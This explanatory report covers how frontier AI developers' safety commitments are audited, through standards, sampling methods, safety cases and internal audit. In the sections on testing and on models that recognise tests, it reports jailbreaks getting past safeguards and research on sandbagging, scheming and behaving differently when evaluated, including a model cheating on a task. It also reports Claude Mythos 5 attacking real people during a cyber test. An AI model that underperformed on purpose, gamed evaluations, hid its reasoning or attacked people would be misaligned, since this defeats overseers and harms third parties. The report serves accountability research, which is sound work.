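- Level 2: professionals who attack many targets opportunistically.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
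- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND's recommendations are quite concrete. For example, a company should keep all copies of its weights on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. An auditor could check this by listing every system that holds a copy and reviewing who can log in to each. It is much harder to confirm that a company has reached a particular level. An assessor cannot arrange for a state agency to attack the company as a test, so they have to check whether the recommended measures are in place and judge whether they would be enough. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

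RAND does not certify companies, so a developer that cites RAND's security scale is making a claim about itself. A claim of security "roughly equal" to level 4 could mean that the developer has taken every measure RAND lists for that level or that it has used its own substitutes.

NIST is adapting its general security guidance to AI. Its *Cyber AI Profile*, issued as a preliminary draft, applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which select and adjust controls from its main security catalogue for AI systems. Both are advisory, but security staff already know the underlying documents, and auditors have long checked such controls.

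### What exists for controlling agents

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes it as a framework of more than 50 controls covering risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An auditor examines the company's evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter.

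One control, as LatticeFlow AI restates it, requires safeguards that "restrict AI agent system access and actions to those consistent with operational context". For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries shouldn't be able to change a customer's bank details. A tester can check this by asking the agent to make such a change. However, the company that gives the agent its duties also describes the context, so if those duties are very broad, very little will count as unauthorised.

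AIUC-1 does not define "agent", so the company also chooses which agent to certify. A developer could get a certificate for a customer service agent while its researchers used far more powerful agents that nobody had tested against the standard. A buyer needs to check which agent, model version and tools the certificate covers.

SOC 2 is older and more general. In a SOC 2 examination, licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). One criterion calls for "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures" to protect information, so the accountant might check whether former employees can still log in. The accountant then issues a report with an opinion, not a certificate. The report does not cover risks specific to agents.

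SOC 2 and AIUC-1 therefore complement each other. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has also proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

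AIUC has conflicting roles. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents.

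This reply is somewhat persuasive for ordinary losses, such as an agent that issues refunds by mistake. It is less so for the catastrophic risks that developers' safety frameworks cover, because an insurer normally pays only up to the limit of its policy. If an agent caused $1 billion of damage under a policy with a $50 million limit, someone else would bear most of the loss.

### Is consensus worth the wait?

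One company can produce a standard quickly if it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, as happened with AIUC-1. Formal standards bodies are slower because they have to consult many interest groups, but critics doubt that they listen to them equally. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting in Europe.

The Commission disputes this, citing a March 2025 survey in which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and the EU gives it an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says ANEC contributed to EN 18286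 from the beginning.

This is good evidence that industry does not write European standards alone, but it does not show who has the most influence. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and a large company can afford to send staff to every meeting for years. The Commission acknowledges that consumer, environmental and labour groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

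Outsiders cannot easily investigate further, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's minutes or its members' employers. The Commission has no list of employers either. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. The Commission argues, correctly, that the work needs industry's technical expertise, but that is also a good reason to disclose who employs the experts.

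The price of standards is a smaller obstacle for developers than for people who want to check on those developers. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German draft of EN 18286 at €149.80 or more. At that price, a journalist who needed ten standards to understand one company's obligations would pay about €1,500. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after it has cited a standard. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the right to see the text is strongest after the chance to change it has passed.

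The case for consensus is that a standard is more likely to be workable and fair if it has survived objections from many countries and interests. A shared standard also gives companies one set of rules for a large market. But a committee can only include what its members agree on, and experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities and how much risk is acceptable. Consensus therefore works better for record-keeping, access controls and quality management than for frontier testing, where a standard that took three years to write could require obsolete tests.

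Guidance that its writers can revise every few months seems more practical for frontier testing, provided that developers do not write it alone. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet and set standards, which may be quick but would let companies shape the criteria for their own audits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments set safety standards that build on industry practice, while keeping authority over the requirements. It also proposes that countries agree on compatible test specifications, so that a regulator in one country can use a credible assessment from another.

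## How is a broad principle turned into something an auditor can test?

Every frontier developer accepts the principle "protect model weights from theft" in some form, but an auditor can't pass or fail a company by checking its records against a principle that broad. Someone first has to decide what the company must do and what evidence would count. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI still lacks settled audit criteria, so companies and auditors make many of these decisions case by case.

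### The steps from principle to finding

| Step | What it is | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim | Protect model weights from theft |
| Requirement | What the company must do | Give access only to people who need it for their work |
| Control | A procedure or technical measure that the company operates | A storage system that blocks access until the owner of the weights approves it, and a regular review |
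| Criterion | A statement that evidence can show to be true or false | A named owner approved each person's access beforehand and reviewed it within 90 days |
| Evidence | Records, observations and interviews | The access list, dated approvals and review records |
| Test | What the auditor does with the evidence | Pick 60 access grants at random and compare the dates |
| Finding | The result, judged against the criterion | No exceptions, or a nonconformity for each grant that failed |

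The auditor has to check both the design of a control and its operation. Following one access request from start to finish shows whether the storage system blocks people until the owner approves. Reviewing access grants from the whole year shows whether staff kept using the system or bypassed it.

Even the criterion in the table doesn't specify whether owners can approve their own access, or whether one review is enough for someone who keeps access for a year. It also covers only people, although software accounts and AI agents may be able to read the weights too. If the auditor and the company don't settle these points before the test, the company can argue that an awkward case was never covered. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors adopt "pre-registration" from science, fixing the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone knows the results.

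### Checking who can reach the weights

Suppose a developer has granted access to its weights 1,200 times. An auditor picks 60 of these grants at random and finds that all of them meet the criterion. Some of the other 1,140 may still have failed, but the auditor can calculate a likely upper limit on how many did.

If a share *p* of all grants are exceptions, the chance that one randomly chosen grant is in order is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 60 are is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent. If the exception rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of drawing a clean sample. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 4.9 per cent of the grants, or some 58, are exceptions.

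Finding one exception raises the upper limit to about 7.7 per cent, or 92 grants. A sample of 300 with no exceptions would lower the limit to about 1 per cent.

These figures are valid only if the auditor picks grants at random. An auditor who picks risky grants, such as those of people who have left the company, is more likely to find a failure but can't apply the percentage to the rest. If the dates are in a database, a short program can check all 1,200 grants and remove the sampling error. The auditor would still need to look at some reviews by hand, because an owner who marked 200 grants as reviewed in one minute probably read none of them.

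The company also supplies the list of 1,200 grants. The list may leave out people who can reach a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server, so the auditor should compare it with the current permissions on every system that holds the weights.

Even a perfect result would not prove that the weights are safe from theft. An employee with proper approval could copy them, and a hacker who was never granted access could use that employee's password or exploit a flaw in the storage system. The exceptions also differ in seriousness, since one unapproved account held by a spy matters more than 57 late reviews.

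Other criteria can cover some of these routes, for example by limiting how much data can leave the system or requiring hired hackers to attempt a break-in. Someone must still judge whether the measures together would stop a given kind of attacker, which is the question RAND's security levels are based on.

### Testing whether a model will help build a weapon

The principle "the model will not help anyone build a weapon" is harder to test because it covers everything the model might ever do. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get useful instructions for a biological weapon and all of them fail, the formula used for the access grants gives an upper limit on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent.

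A 1 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for access reviews, but a safeguard that fails that often gives little protection against someone who can try thousands of times. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on average, a person who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, yet the model would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the 300-attempt test. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

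Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem of scale. Test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether a single answer was harmful. A query that a model refuses 99 times out of 100 then counts as a 1 per cent risk instead of a pass.

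The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small test can be used to forecast the result of a larger one. They tested this on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer could take such a forecast as a warning to add safeguards, but it is imprecise for a pass mark, because a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

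The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers learn from refusals and share what works. Once someone publishes a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, other people's chance of success can rise from almost zero to near certainty. Three hundred attempts that all use the same failed trick are therefore much weaker evidence than 300 different ones.

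The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In one example from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But AISI still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

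A better criterion could be based on time and effort, for example that five specialists who know how the safeguards work cannot find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. This is closer to what a serious attacker would do than a fixed list of questions, but it doesn't show what a larger team could do in a year.

Testers must also define "help". A model may give a correct answer that is in any textbook, or it may refuse a direct request but answer ten harmless-looking questions that together provide the same information. Experts can write a marking guide for such cases, but an auditor should check that different experts reach similar results when they use it.

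### Why "adequate" and "acceptable" are hard to test

Words like "adequate" leave open what to measure and where the limit is, so two auditors can examine the same security system and disagree over whether it is adequate without either having made a mistake.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model illustrates the difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend), but did not define "severe harm".

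In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore had to define "severe" themselves before they could assess the argument. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That is reasonable, but the reviewers replied that until society agrees on a limit, the developer must state what scale of harm its argument covers. They were right, because people can dispute a stated limit, and without one the company can decide afterwards that a particular harm didn't count.

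A company can make "adequate security" testable in several ways, each with a drawback. It can set a number, such as the 90 days for access reviews, but staff may then concentrate on that number and neglect other dangers. It can promise protection at least as strong as for its previous model, but this carries over any weakness in the old protection. It can also require the head of security to approve the arrangements in writing. An auditor can easily find the signature, but it is not much evidence that the judgement was sound.

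Commitments that leave a company discretion cause a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 50 per cent for outside review of its safeguards, because the company was mostly free to decide whether to seek such a review. A partial score is useful for comparing policies, but an auditor must either record a nonconformity or not.

Vague words are useful because nobody can list every future method of attack, and a duty to maintain "adequate" security still applies when attackers invent a new one. Courts have given words such as "reasonable" a more definite meaning over many cases, but few such decisions so far concern frontier AI.

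### The argument over principles alone

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued against relying on broad principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can work with such principles because doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers had none of these advantages, so agreement on words such as "fairness" could hide disagreement about what to do.

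Elizabeth Seger's reply, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepted that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules but argued that they could still influence the culture in which developers work. That may be true, but an auditor would find such influence hard to test. The law now deals with part of Mittelstadt's complaint about accountability, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Proven methods are still lacking, as the weapons example shows.

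*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposes a method for a company's own auditors. They would set the scope of an audit using the company's stated principles, map the people and system involved, collect documents, test the system, and then consider whether to release it. Internal auditors can do this during development, when the company can still change the product, and they can see material that outsiders cannot. Their weakness is that they work for the company they are judging.

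*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, concluded that even third-party audits were unlikely to make companies accountable unless lawmakers also designed the surrounding institutions well. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone depends too much on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

### Rules, principles and safety cases compared

A lawmaker or company can write a requirement as a detailed rule, a general principle or a duty to produce a safety case.

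| Form | Example for model weights | What the auditor judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | A named owner must approve access beforehand and review it within 90 days | Whether the records match the rule | The company can comply while thieves use another route |
| General principle | Security must be proportionate to the harm that theft could cause | Whether the company's measures are reasonable | Auditors may disagree, and companies can defend weak measures |
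| Safety case | The company must show why a criminal group is unlikely to steal the weights | Whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion | Review takes time and expertise, and one false premise can undermine the whole argument |

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it. It applies both questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations and the security of weights. The answers can differ between practices. For example, a legislature could write the rule on access reviews itself but leave the choice of biological tests to an expert agency that can revise them every few months.

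California leaves most details to the companies, but Singer and colleagues write that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid rules can turn audits into box-ticking and that loose rules let companies look for a lenient auditor. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure instead of what it was meant to represent. For example, a developer judged on 300 fixed questions could train its model to refuse just those 300. They suggest keeping the goals general and stable while auditors regularly update the methods. Detailed rules seem better for access approvals and incident logs, though, because they make it harder for a company to explain away a failure to comply.

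### How a safety case works

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal. The operator can therefore use a design that existing rules don't cover, as long as it can justify the design.

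A safety case usually starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports these with evidence. It also needs an argument at each step for why the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline of an AI safety case for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without such an argument. A reader can see which tests the model failed but not why failing them rules out an attack.

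DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two main steps. The first is the claim that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is an argument, based on test results, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both steps are correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment.

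The six reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and found weaknesses in both steps, starting with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

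In both cases, an ordinary change made with privileged access was enough, without any stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. The premise as written fails even if DeepMind replies that these were accidents and its argument concerned deliberate sabotage. A model attempting sabotage could presumably make the same kind of change.

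The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They also could not tell which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model under "internal deployment", or whether the assessed system included tools and long-term memory.

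It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. The reviewers applied the stricter standard that a deployment decision would need. They praised DeepMind for making its reasoning unusually explicit. This explicitness is also the best argument for safety cases, since outsiders could find the weak premise only because DeepMind had written it down.

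Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this when they write the safety argument after building the model. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce dangers throughout the design, not only because test flights don't crash. An auditor can look for signs of paper safety by checking when staff wrote each part of the safety case and whether any objection changed the design or delayed a release.

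An auditor also needs to ask what probability each phrase in a conclusion stands for and how independent the supporting evidence is. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several independent pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but if all four claims depended on the model behaving normally in tests, one shared flaw could weaken them all.

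### Does a test measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. A multiple-choice virology exam may measure knowledge well but be a poor guide to whether a novice could do the laboratory work. A realistic test of a customer service agent may still miss how the same model behaves when it has access to a company's source code.

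Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check both kinds of validity and to confirm that the tested version matches the released one. They also want determined attackers to test safeguards, since a filter that stops careless users may fail against skilled ones. Companies should not keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. Auditors can add distinctive marker text to their test files to detect later whether a model was trained on those files.

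Deliberate underperformance by a model, which researchers call sandbagging, is a harder problem. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test for it 95 per cent of the time, and a model with the ability fails 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who starts with even odds and sees the model fail can be 95 per cent confident that it lacks the ability. But if models with the ability often hid it and failed 80 per cent of the time, the same result would raise the auditor's confidence only from 50 to 54 per cent.

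### Models that recognise tests

A model that hides an ability only when it matters has to recognise that it is in a test. AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the models discussed in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The article adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

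A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic's investigators looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 per cent of their audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor needs that information to correct the test results.

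A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how common it is.

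Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. An auditor therefore can't assume that every model does better in tests than in real use and lower its score to compensate.

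Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some of these guesses, but this method is becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also work out that it is being tested without its written reasoning showing this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

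Bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

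Good behaviour is harder to interpret, so auditors also need evidence from outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. A safety framework could turn this into a criterion by requiring the developer to run each important test with and without signs that it is a test, compare the results with a random sample of real use, and report the differences. This would work best for common behaviour, such as cutting corners in programming tasks. For the most serious danger, an auditor would have few real cases to compare with the test, because real attempts to build a biological weapon are so rare.

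## How do developers check their own compliance?

A rule that the owner of a model's weights must review access every 90 days achieves little unless someone checks the reviews. The developer's own employees can do this throughout the year, usually with more evidence than an outsider gets. But they may have to judge their colleagues, their own earlier work or the executives who set their pay. Banks and other large companies try to reduce this problem by dividing the work among three groups, which risk managers call the "three lines" model.

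### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, publishes the best-known version of the model. The table applies it to a developer that has promised to test every AI model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons.

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do about the promise | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Teams that build models and operate controls | Run the test and fix the problems it reveals | Management |
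| Second | Risk, security and compliance staff | Write the test procedure and check that every release has a result | Management |
| Third | Internal audit | Examine whether the other two groups did their work properly | The board of directors |

Suppose the testing team skips the test for a small update because it thinks the update can't have made the model more dangerous. The compliance staff should notice the missing result, but if they have informally agreed that small updates don't need the test, they would see nothing wrong. An internal auditor who compared the list of releases with the published promise would find the missing test, and could tell the directors without permission from the executives who approved the release.

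*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that internal auditors who report directly to the board would give it a more accurate picture of the company's risks. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. The paper acknowledges that audits slow other work down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice.

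The White House accord calls for developers to have an internal team that checks their controls and an independent board committee that receives the team's reports, according to Mascellino. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to decide who is responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets each company decide how to organize the rest of this oversight.

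### How internal audit could work at an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the main design choices. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it.

A developer's audit plan could cover models, the systems around them, and the people who make decisions. Auditing a model is the most direct way to examine the danger, for example by checking whether a filter blocks harmful answers under attack. But the results go out of date as soon as attackers find new methods, and the audit can delay a release. An audit of the surrounding systems, such as logs and access controls, stays valid for longer. It can show whether staff would notice a successful attack on the filter, but not how often such attacks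 succeed.

Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left a known software flaw unpatched. They conclude that a developer needs audits at all these levels.

The company must also choose whether its own staff or an outside firm will do the audit. Its staff know the systems and can examine secret material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Auditors from the safety team may have to judge controls they recently designed, so the company would need a waiting period before they could audit that work. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information,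 knows less about how the company works, and may also be selling the company consulting services.

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material could then stay with internal staff, or even with the chief audit executive alone. This protects secrets, but the specialists have to trust a company employee's account of evidence they can't see.

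Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. At an AI developer, that access would include model weights. The company can reduce the risk of theft by letting auditors inspect material for a limited time, in a secure environment that records what they do. If it still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

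The timing of audits is a harder problem. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously and spare staff repeated requests for documents, but someone then has to audit the checking software. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits of decision-making, more frequent audits of the areas that change fastest, and automated checks where the evidence is already digital.

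These proposals adapt methods from banking and other industries, and the paper does not test them at an AI developer. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any existing checks, internal or external, covered developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### Who is responsible at the leading companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, settles questions about what the policy means and receives reports of possible breaches. These duties combine the first two lines. An officer who approved a release based on a generous interpretation of a rule would also be responsible for making sure the company followed that rule.

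Anthropic also promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly, but the policy does not specify who does this or whether they report to the board. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not assess whether the results were safe. The policy gives oversight to the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and mentions neither an internal audit department nor a board safety committee. The policy took effect before the White House accord and was still the current version on 2 December 2026, so Anthropic may still add the committee that the accord calls for.

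In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release. OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. If those briefings are its main source of information, the committee is judging a decision from evidence that the decision's supporters selected. An internal audit team that reported to the committee would give it a second source.

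Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the company's response to dangerous capabilities. These councils are part of management, so they do not replace a third line. xAI's arrangement may be the least developed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, says Elon Musk has stated that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. In the three lines model, that shared responsibility is only the first line.

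### How staff can report a breach

Team members know when they have skipped a test, but an auditor who visits once a year may never find out. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose to send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

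Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporting employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. This rule is useful because managers could otherwise hide a problem from the directors by deciding that a complaint had no basis. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

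Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something, such as a late test, might be a violation, without having to accuse a colleague.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations, and commits the company to investigating them. But a reporting channel depends on staff knowing the rules and noticing violations.

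### The procedures Anthropic missed in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found four ways in which it had not fully met the requirements.

| What Anthropic missed | What it changed |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the wording arguably required | It clarified the wording |
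| Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it try several times or reason in writing | It began to track these omissions |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show a required safety margin, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale | It noted in the policy that its methods could not yet measure this margin reliably |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, especially since the testers used the time to improve their work. The weak tests are more worrying, because a model that has only one attempt at a task may look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have mattered much, though it was assessing its own tests.

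In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. Its reasons were plausible, since a rigid deadline can lead to rushed tests and nobody can measure something unmeasurable. But the managers who missed a requirement shouldn't be the only people to decide that it was wrong. An internal auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on whether to relax the rule or improve the testing.

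### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so the staff who monitor those logs had no record of them.

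Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Red-teaming accounted for 378 of the other 440. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

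This is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse, but Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its suppliers. That person's conversations would have been among the 378, most of which the reviewers did not read. If the 30 came from that group and none was misuse, there could still be up to 34 cases among the 378, at 95 per cent confidence, by the sampling method used for access grants. Reading all 378 would have removed this doubt with little effort.

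Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off. The company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist. An internal audit could have looked for such gaps by listing every route to the models and checking whether the filters ran on each one.

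The August report also describes mistakes Anthropic made more than once. Developers try to keep a model's written reasoning out of the grading during training, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that earns better grades, and monitors could no longer rely on it. Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to grading in 5.1 per cent of training episodes. It had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more. Anthropic also repeatedly trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, partly because nobody noticed for several model generations that the filters were misconfigured.

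Repeated failures suggest that Anthropic corrected faults without testing whether the corrections worked. Internal auditors normally keep a list of earlier findings and check later whether they have been fixed. thezvi thinks the disclosures reflect well on Anthropic overall, because most were voluntary and he had expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that has disclosed no failures may have had fewer, looked less carefully, or chosen not to report them.

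### Why insiders see more

Two reviews of Anthropic's August report had very different levels of access. In the internal review, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to staff messages, internal documents and code, and asked whether the section on misalignment left anything out. The 24-minute review found that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave.

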